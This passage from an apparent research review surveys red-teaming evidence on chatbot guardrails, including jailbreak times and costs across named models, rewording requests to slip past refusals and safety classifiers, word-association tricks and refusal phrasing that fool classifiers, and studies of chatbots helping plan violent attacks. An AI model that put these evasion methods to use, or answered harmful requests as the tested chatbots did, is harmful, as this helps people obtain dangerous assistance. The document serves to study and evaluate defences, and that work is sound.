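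Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the guardrails useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to rise above the limit, because people who had just gained full access still needed time to make use of it. A developer that responded within one month would have been quick enough. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead anyone new to attempt misuse, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak spreads widely on social media. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if a person with full access could cause large-scale harm within days.

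Anthropic also concedes that a novice might get a good plan from the chatbot in one short session and then carry it out over several months without further help, in which case a later repair would achieve nothing. The company says it can't be confident how likely this is, and that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. A jailbreak that circulates privately among a few people may also last much longer than a public one. None of these repairs apply to an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

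### Who crosses a barrier when crossing is free

China's internet censorship is an example of a barrier that people can cross. In 2015 people in China could choose from more than a dozen tools for reaching blocked websites, priced from nothing to 25 dollars a month, but only about 3 per cent of the country's internet users regularly bought one. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what would happen if the cost fell to zero.

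The researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and gave a random subset free access for 18 months to one of the best tools for reaching blocked websites. The tool took less than a minute to set up. The researchers could see which foreign websites these students visited, though not what they read on encrypted sites such as Facebook. Some students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news, first through newsletters about blocked sites and later through quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer found in the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

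Only 55 per cent of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it. At the same time, 86 per cent of students who won a free video-streaming account activated that within a week, so the students were not simply ignoring free offers. About a quarter of those who activated the tool made little use of it, and fewer than 5 per cent of active users regularly read foreign news sites. These figures suggest that out of 1,000 students with a free and easy way through the barrier, about 20 at most became regular readers of what the government most wanted to hide.

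The experiment gives defenders weak evidence that small obstacles deter people who do want something. Chen and Yang had removed nearly every obstacle to crossing the barrier, and most students still didn't read the news, mainly because they weren't interested. Fear doesn't seem to explain it, since the students knew that the tool logged their activity, and most of those who used it, men and women alike, still visited pornographic sites at least once.

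Interest was also easy to raise. The quizzes got students reading the *New York Times*, and they kept reading it after the payments stopped. About 23 per cent of the students who received both the tool and the encouragement paid to renew their access when the free period ended. In April 2016, a group of students noticed that the government had blocked *The Economist* and spent more time on it than before. If guardrails work partly because few people think of asking a chatbot for dangerous help, publicity about what chatbots refuse to say could weaken them.

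The experiment is a better guide to curious users than to determined attackers, partly because Chen and Yang left 331 students, 18 per cent of those they had recruited, out of the random assignment. They excluded these students for already using tools to get past the barrier. This made sense in a study of the effects of new access, but it removed the people who had wanted access enough to get it on their own. At the start of the study, the excluded students were willing to pay 70 per cent more for access than the others.

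Would-be attackers are more like those 331. They already want the information, and a person planning an attack has a stronger reason to keep trying than a student who has missed a news story. Chen and Yang also calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many more students had free access, because few would read sensitive news and those who did would pass on only some of it to their friends. That reasoning doesn't apply to a guardrail against weapons, because one successful attacker could do enormous harm without telling anybody else.

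## Tests of whether guardrails respond to words or to meaning

Some chatbots still use literal keyword lists, and in China official standards describe how to build one. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260, the committee that drafts the country's cybersecurity standards, says that a company offering a chatbot to the public should keep a "keyword library" of at least 10,000 entries and update it at least weekly. The library has to cover 17 risks. Eight count as violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, harming the country's image or promoting terrorism, and each should have at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, with at least 100 keywords each. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides where most of the 10,000 go. Biological and chemical weapons have no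 category of their own, though TC260 tells companies in the general provisions to watch for such uses.

The numbers in TC260's document are recommendations, marked by the word "should", and a company that misses one can still pass the safety assessment. The national standard that followed in November 2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, keeps the same numbers but moves them to an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text still requires companies to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. If a model runs on the user's device, the company must use keyword libraries or similar technology to check what the model writes. The standard's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists it as recommended rather than mandatory. But companies have to register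 a service with the internet regulator before launch, and one purpose of the standard is to support that registration. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, by the think tank CEIAS.

TC260's 2024 test required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions had to include some about China's political system, ethnic groups and history, subjects where a list of political keywords would wrongly flag the most questions.

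*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) tested the filters in five Chinese chatbots. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, four of them (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao) each blocked the same questions in all five rounds of testing, as a fixed list would. Lantern adds that all 41 questions blocked on input contained a combination of keywords that was enough to trigger the block by itself, and that the researchers found a way to get every one of them past the filter. Filters on the answers were erratic. Of 349 questions whose answers a chatbot blocked at least once, only 29 led to a block every time, probably because a chatbot words its answer differently on each attempt and a listed term may not appear every time.

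These chatbots have learned guardrails as well. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* tested models on 145 political questions and found that Chinese models refused much more often than foreign ones. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers on 99 heavily censored topics with the reasoning it wrote before answering. On nearly all of the topics, the reasoning contained more words related to the question than the answer did. The model had brought up relevant material and then left it out of the answer, which a list of forbidden questions cannot explain.

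### How much depends on wording

Learned guardrails should do better than a list, but o3 responded in opposite ways to two similar requests, which suggested that these guardrails can also react to wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how much wording matters on 647 harmful requests.

The requests came from three public benchmarks and covered violence and weapons, hacking, drugs, fraud, harassment and other subjects. Karne used a language model to produce three versions of each. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version leaves it implied. Two language models checked that every version asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne gave each version to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, eight times and counted a request as answered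 if at least one response gave the harmful help.

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt version, 71 in their direct version and 340 in their indirect version. Changing only the wording, from blunt to indirect, raised the number 28-fold. Gemma answered 60 of the requests in the benchmarks' published wording. A developer who tested only that wording would have recorded a refusal rate of 91 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the indirect versions.

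Gemma would be right to answer an indirect request if it were a milder one, so Karne graded the answers against the original request. For 344 of the 647 requests, Gemma refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of these 344, or 86 per cent.

The result supports the critics on an important point, because for many subjects people can easily get past Gemma's trained refusal by rewording a request, which takes little time and no technical skill. The refusal still stops nearly everyone who states a harmful purpose outright, and curious or impulsive users may do that more often than people with a plan. The experiment can't show how often users do so, because Karne chose the wording of the requests.

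### What the classifiers caught

Developers add classifiers to catch harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer, but the usual way of scoring classifiers doesn't measure this. A classifier that catches 90 of 100 harmful requests scores well, but it adds nothing if the model would have refused those 90 anyway.

Karne therefore counted, for each classifier, how many of the 344 requests had a version that the classifier missed and Gemma answered. The four text classifiers were Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI. Karne set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary, harmless requests.

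| Classifier | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 153 |

All four classifiers flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, but Gemma needed them least for blunt requests. The best classifier missed four in nine of the 344 requests that mattered. With thresholds low enough to flag 10 per cent of harmless requests, the classifiers still missed more than a third of the 344 on average.

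Karne tested three probes on the model's internal state, and they did no better, missing between 259 and 270. In this experiment the information inside the model also changed with the wording, although the theoretical results gave a reason to prefer such probes to outside filters.

Adding a second classifier helped little. The best pair Karne tried missed 108 of the 344 requests. If the mistakes of gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard were unrelated, only about 79 would get past both. Two classifiers also raise more false alarms than one, and when Karne allowed gpt-oss-safeguard as many false alarms as the best pair, it missed 116 on its own. With false alarms held at 1 per cent, no pair that blocked a request when either classifier flagged it did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and combining all seven detectors did worse.

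These figures are not failure rates for ChatGPT or Claude. Gemma ran without the layers that a commercial service adds, with reasoning switched off and answers cut off after a few hundred words. Karne repeated the main test on one other open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, which answered even more of the indirect requests (482). The text classifiers saw only the request, so a filter on the answer might have caught some of what they missed. Automated judges did most of the labelling, though people checked samples.

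The three benchmarks cover general harms, and Karne left out the most sensitive categories because the model that did the rewriting refused them. The 122 requests about violence and weapons showed the same pattern as the rest, but they are not specialist questions about pathogens or nerve agents. Some developers train separate classifiers on much narrower material for those questions, and the next section describes testers' direct attacks on those classifiers.

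### Why a classifier reads style as harm

Karne's explanation is that the classifiers and the model have both learned to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. A classifier turns a request into a long series of numbers before classifying it. For half of the requests, Karne averaged the difference between the blunt version's numbers and the indirect version's. Adding this average difference to the numbers for another indirect request should make the classifier treat that request as blunt, although its text stays the same.

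Qwen3Guard had flagged 26 per cent of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. After Karne added the difference, it flagged all of them, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Karne then calculated the difference from harmless requests alone, which contain no information about harm, and Qwen3Guard still flagged 96 per cent. It had therefore learned, in large part, to detect bluntness. Karne notes that the test covered one classifier and one kind of intervention, and treats the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

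Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. A model picks up a feature that happens to go with the right answer in its training data, and relies on it even where that connection no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces it to accidental patterns in datasets and gives examples from image recognition, language and other areas. The bakery's classifier could fail in the same way. If every rival in its training examples wrote "give me" and every customer wrote "could you tell me", politeness would be the easiest feature to learn. The classifier would then let a polite rival have the recipe and block an answer to an abrupt customer with a nut allergy.

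Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found almost exactly this in WildGuard's training data, much of which a language model had written. The safe examples tend to be questions and the harmful ones tend to be commands. To find the words most closely tied to each label, they used the formula

association = P(word and label) × log(P(label, given the word) ÷ P(label))

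Suppose half of the training examples are harmful, and "write" appears in 10 per cent of all examples, 90 per cent of which are harmful. Its association with the harmful label is 0.09 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.05. A word that appears in one example in a thousand, always a harmful one, scores 0.0007. The formula gives high scores to words that are both common and unevenly split between harmful and harmless examples, which are the most useful for a model to learn.

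Tasawong and colleagues then strung together random selections from the 100 words most associated with harm. The strings meant nothing, so a classifier that understood meaning would have let them pass. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally rejected more of the strings as they got longer, but not when the words were chosen regardless of their association with harm. When the researchers exploited this bias toward particular words on 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard accepted up to 135 and WildGuard up to 20.

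Classifiers that check answers can also respond to wording rather than meaning. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard's training data were labelled "unharmful". A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the language of refusal as a sign of safety, even in an answer that also contains something harmful. In a test on 282 harmful answers, refusal wording changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless in up to 38 per cent of cases, while neutral wording did so in less than 1 per cent. The figure for refusal wording was about 5 per cent for two classifiers trained on a wider variety of safe answers. Feng and colleagues also identified a small set of internal components responsible for this effect. Suppressing them cut the average rate of changed verdicts across seven classifiers from 16 per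 cent to 3 per cent without retraining.

The critics' phrase "keyword-style" fairly describes part of this behaviour, because each of these classifiers relies partly on vocabulary and style, which a user can change without changing the request.

### When harmless requests look harmful

A guardrail that reacts to certain words will also block harmless requests that contain them. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, measures this with 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. At the time, many chatbots refused questions of this kind. The classifiers have since become much better at this test. Karne reports that those without extra training wrongly flagged 0 to 4 per cent of its prompts.

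OR-Bench, a later and much larger benchmark, is harder because its safe prompts come close to a harmful subject instead of merely containing an alarming word. Tasawong and colleagues ran six classifiers at their default settings on both benchmarks and reported precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. WildGuard's precision was 98 per cent on XSTest but only 40 per cent on OR-Bench, where six in ten of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Llama Guard 3 had the highest precision on OR-Bench, at 73 per cent, but it missed 18 per cent of the harmful prompts, while WildGuard missed less than 1 per cent.

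WildGuard's results on the two benchmarks differ so much because the benchmarks' wording differs. In XSTest's safe prompts, words associated with safety in WildGuard's training data are about twice as common as words associated with harm. In OR-Bench's safe prompts, it is the other way round. A developer could therefore report a very low or very high over-refusal rate for the same classifier, depending on the benchmark.

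Precision would be far lower in ordinary use, because hardly any requests are harmful. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 are harmful, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100, 99 per cent of the requests it flags are harmless. A large service needs a much lower false-alarm rate than the 1 per cent in Karne's tests, or a second check before it blocks anything, as OpenAI has for Astra.

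Models trained to refuse can acquire the same bias towards alarming words. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before it answers) during safety training. In the first 40 steps, the model learned to refuse partly in response to the standard formatting around each prompt. Over the next 60, it relied less on formatting, but over-refusal kept rising, which suggested that sensitive words had become the trigger. By then it was earning nearly the maximum reward, so further training put little pressure on it to learn a subtler rule. A model can therefore get a near-perfect safety score in training while still following a crude rule.

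Relying on surface features can increase both false alarms and missed attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines models trained to resist attacks while working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The models wrongly refused 25 to 71 per cent of harmless content and missed 73 to 86 per cent of attacks that lacked the usual signs. The tests covered attacks on agents rather than requests for dangerous information, but the paper gives the same cause, that training had taught the models to recognise surface features.

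### Training the shortcut out

The simplest remedy is to subtract the influence of individual words after training. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. The classifier's score for the shuffled prompt then estimates how much of its verdict came from words alone:

adjusted score = original score − (weight × score of the shuffled prompt)

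Subtracting the full effect of words associated with harm raised WildGuard's average precision across six benchmarks from 69 to 75 per cent, but lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught from 94 to 86 per cent. The words had been somewhat informative, since people who ask for harmful things often use them.

Retraining the classifier worked better. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard in several ways on 450 of the 647 requests and tested each version on the other 197. After each round, Karne reset the threshold so that the classifier again flagged 1 per cent of ordinary requests. The table gives the share of indirect requests that the classifier caught, counting only those Gemma would answer, followed by two measures of false alarms.

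| Training examples added | Answered requests caught | False alarms on harmless indirect requests | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as published | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

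Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests nearly closed the gap, but the classifier then flagged 16 per cent of harmless indirect requests. It had seen indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it had learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. Rewriting the harmless examples in three wordings as well removed most of these false alarms and still left detection at 89 per cent. On 24 benchmarks that Karne had not used in training, this version caught 55 per cent of harmful requests on average, up from 44 per cent.

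False alarms on XSTest had meanwhile risen from 0.4 to 9.4 per cent, because alarming words appeared only in the harmful training examples. To correct this, Karne added 1,350 safe prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. False alarms barely fell, and the gains on the 24 outside benchmarks disappeared. Like many jailbreaks, the OR-Bench prompts are indirect and close to a harmful subject. Because all were labelled "safe", the classifier learned to ignore that style. When Karne added the same prompts to a version trained only on the published wording, it caught only 4 per cent of the requests Gemma would answer.

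Karne did better with a more careful set of examples, writing harmless requests that contained alarming words in all three wordings. Karne also penalised the classifier during training if its scores for harmless text moved away from their original values. Together, these changes halved the false alarms on XSTest to 4.8 per cent, but the classifier caught fewer harmful requests that used persuasion. Liu and colleagues used a similar method on trained refusal. They hid one word at a time to find which words most affected a model's refusals, then had another model write harmless requests containing those words. Together with a separate fix for the formatting problem, this reduced over-refusal by more than 58 per cent in two fairly small models.

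Both groups succeeded by making the misleading feature equally common in harmful and harmless examples. This only works for features that someone has already noticed, and Karne's intermediate versions show that training against one shortcut can easily create another. It also can't help when a harmful and a harmless request have the same meaning and differ only in who is asking. Still, the retrained classifiers are good evidence that classifiers react to wording partly because of faults in their training data, which developers can reduce.

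## Attempts by testers to get past deployed guardrails

Testers have to attack a complete commercial chatbot to learn whether the layers missing from Karne's experiments work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been doing this with leading developers for about two years. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

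AISI testers got past the guardrails of two leading models released six months apart, but the later model took much more effort. The tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers guard most heavily. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's guardrails, using a jailbreak that was already public. The later model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

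### What the hours measure

AISI measures how long an expert works to find one attack that gets the model to comply with a large share of the harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. This excludes the years the expert spent learning the skill, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI produced the figures, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

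The two times measure different tasks. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a jailbreak that someone else had discovered, while the 7 hours included discovering a new one. If the expert had published the new jailbreak, the next person might also have needed only 10 minutes. The comparison also covers only two models, so it can't establish a general rate of improvement.

The ratio could also understate the progress. Davies says his team responds to every improvement in guardrails with more sophisticated attacks, so the testers probably used stronger attacks on the later model. He thinks the progress is real but that developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

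### Why some subjects and companies are better protected

Davies's team found similar differences between subjects and between companies. All the times in the table are for experts.

| What differed | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | more than 7 hours |
| Subject (same model) | about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
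| Company (biological misuse) | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Guardrails work better on some subjects than on others, which explains some of the public confusion about jailbreaks. A company can truthfully report that its new model resists attempts to get dangerous information about biology, and within hours somebody can post a harmful answer the model gave about something else. People tend to take each report as describing the whole chatbot.

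A classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons doesn't block requests for help with fraud or harassment. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to guard, because blocking it inconveniences legitimate users less. Protection has gaps even within one subject, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Companies differ mainly in how much work they put into guardrails and in which models they choose to protect. Greater capability alone does not make a model much harder to jailbreak. AISI measured models' resistance to attacks from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company. The models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of scientific questions, accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. A capable model may even be easier to attack if it can follow a conversation that a weaker classifier can't,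 as in Ball and colleagues' proof.

### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence for a strong guardrail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, its researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should block and allow. They used a language model to write many example requests and answers based on the list, then trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

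They then tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computing.

Human testers are a harder test than a fixed set of prompts because they learn from each failure. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak for an early version of the system, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get a more usable version to answer eight forbidden questions. In roughly 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

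The 3,700 hours in the public challenge were spent mostly by people who failed, many of them presumably amateurs, while AISI's 7 hours were spent by an expert who succeeded. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's guardrail was 500 times stronger. Davies says AISI also worked with Anthropic on these classifiers and found several attacks, which the two organisations then fixed together.

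The classifiers have since come to need much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a successor that checks each answer in the context of the conversation, whereas the earlier output classifier checked the answer alone. Light classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to heavier ones, and probes on the model's internal state do some of the classifying. The design used 40 times less computation than running the new full classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, the researchers reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks.

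These numbers are reasonable evidence that a strong guardrail need not be a nuisance, but they come from a company's tests of its own product, and the protection covers a narrow set of subjects. A month after the second paper, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Automation may make attacks cheaper by replacing some of the expert's hours with computing.

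### The same attacks on four companies' models

AISI doesn't name the models in its comparison, so its figures can't help anyone choose between chatbots. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, which names its models, reported in July 2026 the results of trying the same attacks on each of four companies' flagship models. All four companies have since released newer flagship models.

FAR.AI tested 1,500 jailbreaks using a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An automated toolkit assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random from techniques mostly from public sources, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. To save money, FAR.AI first tried every jailbreak on 8 requests per subject. It tried the ones that worked on at least half of those on 24 more, and the ones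 that passed that round on all 72.

A grading model counted an answer as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
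|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The expert's jailbreaks did far better than random ones against the two weaker models. For Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. Neither approach found anything against the two stronger models.

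Such a jailbreak could still exist despite the zeros. If 3 in every 1,000 random jailbreaks worked, a test of 1,000 would miss them all about one time in twenty. FAR.AI therefore gives only a minimum cost for the stronger models. It also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as AISI's automated technique. These cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the best guardrails.

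Grading errors probably made the weaker models look slightly better than they are. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the grading had missed about 24 per cent of the real successes and counted about 2 per cent of the failures as successes.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, says that about fifteen minutes of web searching would turn up the components of some successful jailbreaks. It also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every subject, but the full results don't support this. A jailbreak needed to work in only one subject to count, and none of the expert's jailbreaks was universal in biology for Grok 4.5. Ten had been universal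 in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3, so xAI seems to have improved its biology guardrail while leaving other subjects about as exposed as before, or more so.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, responded that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini. That is fair, and FAR.AI makes a similar point about its own test. But it is a weak defence of Gemini, because nearly half of one person's 500 jailbreaks worked on it, while two competitors blocked them all.

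Anthropic's and OpenAI's results show that better protection was possible at the time, but a person who gives up on Claude can still turn to Grok. AISI argues that strong guardrails on the most capable models are still useful because they delay misuse. A capability that only a few expensive models have today will be cheap and widespread later, and governments and companies can use the time until then to prepare for its misuse. This argument holds only if every leading developer maintains strong guardrails, and in July 2026 at least two of the four did not.

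FAR.AI's attacks were also short, with one message and sometimes a scripted follow-up. Gray Swan has since tested models more persistently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Short tests may therefore overstate how well models guard against weapons misuse, where long conversations matter most.

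### What reporters managed with one jailbreak

People outside the field have also bypassed guardrails. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a simple jailbreak that reporters tried on several OpenAI models. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered a harmful request with clear instructions, and they collected hundreds of such answers about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

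The two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, answered 243 times out of 250. Of the models then available in ChatGPT, o4-mini answered 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 mini 49 per cent. GPT-5, the flagship, refused all 20 times. That is a small sample, since a model that answered one time in ten would still refuse all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. Even so, GPT-5 clearly did much better than the smaller models.

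ChatGPT moved people from GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini once they reached a usage limit, which for free users was 10 messages in five hours. A user could therefore go from a strong guardrail to a weak one just by continuing to chat. Testing only GPT-5 would have missed this failure in how OpenAI deployed its protections.

NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company asked the public to report weaknesses. OpenAI told NBC News that requests for help with mass harm violate its policies, that it may ban users who keep making them, and that it constantly refines its models. Several of the models still appeared vulnerable when NBC News published its findings in October.

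The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and all four refused. Nine months later, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for newer versions of Gemini and Grok. Changes to the models could explain the difference, but more likely, a model's resistance to one jailbreak is weak evidence that it will resist others.

### When a plain request is enough

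Using a jailbreak requires at least looking for one, and a curious or impulsive person may not bother. The chatbot's response to a direct request is what matters for such people.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested chatbot guardrails with CNN in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as users interested in violence and gave ten popular chatbots 18 scenarios, including school shootings, knife attacks, religious bombings and assassinations. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the invented users were 13-year-old boys.

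The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps* found that eight of the ten chatbots tested regularly helped users plan violent attacks. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of an attack. In Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers recall that DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

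Karne found that softer wording could hide a harmful aim from the model. In this test, the prompts contained signs of the aim, and the chatbots answered anyway. The facts were often ordinary, since any gun shop can advise on rifles, and a refusal would not have kept them from anybody. Declining, as Claude did, might still have led the user to reconsider, but the test can't show whether that would change what a real person does next.

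Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour but still eyebrow-raising. Eighteen scenarios are too few for a precise ranking of ten products, and "willing to assist" covers a wide range of help. The gap between Claude and the eight chatbots that regularly helped is harder to dismiss, because it shows refusing such requests was technically possible.

Chatbots refuse plain requests more reliably when the requests are technical and obviously dangerous. FAR.AI also sent its requests without jailbreaks, and in chemistry and explosives every model refused nearly all of them, including the two that jailbreaks easily defeated. So even a weak guardrail can stop people who ask outright for a chemical weapon and give up after a refusal. But The Decoder reports that some real users of ChatGPT received step-by-step guides.

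### Whether the answers were any good

Most of these tests count an answer as a success when the model stops refusing and gives specific instructions, even if the instructions are wrong. FAR.AI's staff asked whether answers were detailed enough for an expert to check, but had no experts check them.

NBC News asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to read ten answers about biological weapons that a jailbreak had drawn from gpt-oss-120b. Many individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. Ten answers from one fairly small model are a limited sample, though, and a copy of the model without guardrails might have made the same mistakes.

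Researchers need questions with known answers to tell errors caused by a jailbreak from the model's own errors. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics, and then jailbroke the models to make them answer. They compared these answers with those the models gave before the refusal training. Accuracy generally fell across eight kinds of jailbreak, by up to 92 per cent in the worst case.

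Suppose a model normally solves 90 problems in 100, and a jailbreak makes it answer every time but cuts its accuracy by two thirds. A tester who counts only whether the model answers would record a success rate of 100 per cent, but the user would get 30 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, with no easy way to tell which are which. Those errors would be a serious obstacle in a long laboratory procedure, where one bad step can ruin the rest.

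Defenders can no longer rely much on jailbreaks making a model's answers less accurate. The *AI Security Leaderboard* cites 2026 research that found this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable. AISI likewise says that its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without guardrails. Anthropic's 2025 report of less detailed answers is weak evidence to the contrary. On balance, a skilled attacker who gets past a current model's guardrails can probably get most of the information the model is able to provide.

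An accurate answer can be useless to a person who can't follow it. AISI warns that a model's compliance with a request does not show whether a novice could use the information. The answer's value also depends on what the person could have found elsewhere.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a dispute over that last point in June 2026, involving Claude Fable 5. Three days after the model's release, the US government barred non-citizens from using it. Amazon had reportedly discovered a jailbreak that let the model search for weaknesses in software, which its guardrails were supposed to prevent. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everybody. It restored access on 1 July with a new system for detecting such attempts.

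Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, called it "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious work than other public models did. But if testers can eventually break every system, a government can't sensibly withdraw a model whenever somebody finds a jailbreak. It has to ask how many harmful requests the jailbreak opens up and how much the answers add to what is already available. When the government acted, there was no agreed scale for either, and Anthropic later called for the industry to create one.

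### What the price means to an attacker

Testers work under easier conditions than attackers do. A company that has invited them won't permanently ban them or report them to the police, so they can fail repeatedly without consequence. An attacker risks a ban or a police report, but needs only one jailbreak, can choose the weakest chatbot and may get the jailbreak free from somebody else.

A novice with the budget of nearly $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow could easily afford the $278 for Gemini, and perhaps even $14,000. Seven hours would hardly delay a project of several weeks either, but that figure is for an expert, and nobody has worked out how long a novice would take. Novices might need less time than AISI expects, at least for some models and questions. In one trial, covered in the next section, most novices reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite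 the guardrails.

Ten minutes of searching might deter someone who is acting on impulse. The share of people a guardrail stops, b in the earlier formula, therefore depends as much on who is asking as on the guardrail. Red-teaming can show that people can get past a guardrail and roughly how much effort that takes for a certain kind of tester. It can't measure b, because nobody in these tests was deciding whether a harmful project was worth the trouble. It also can't measure r, the advantage the chatbot gives those who get through, because no tester attempted the project both with and without the chatbot's answers.

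## Trials of what chatbots add to the internet

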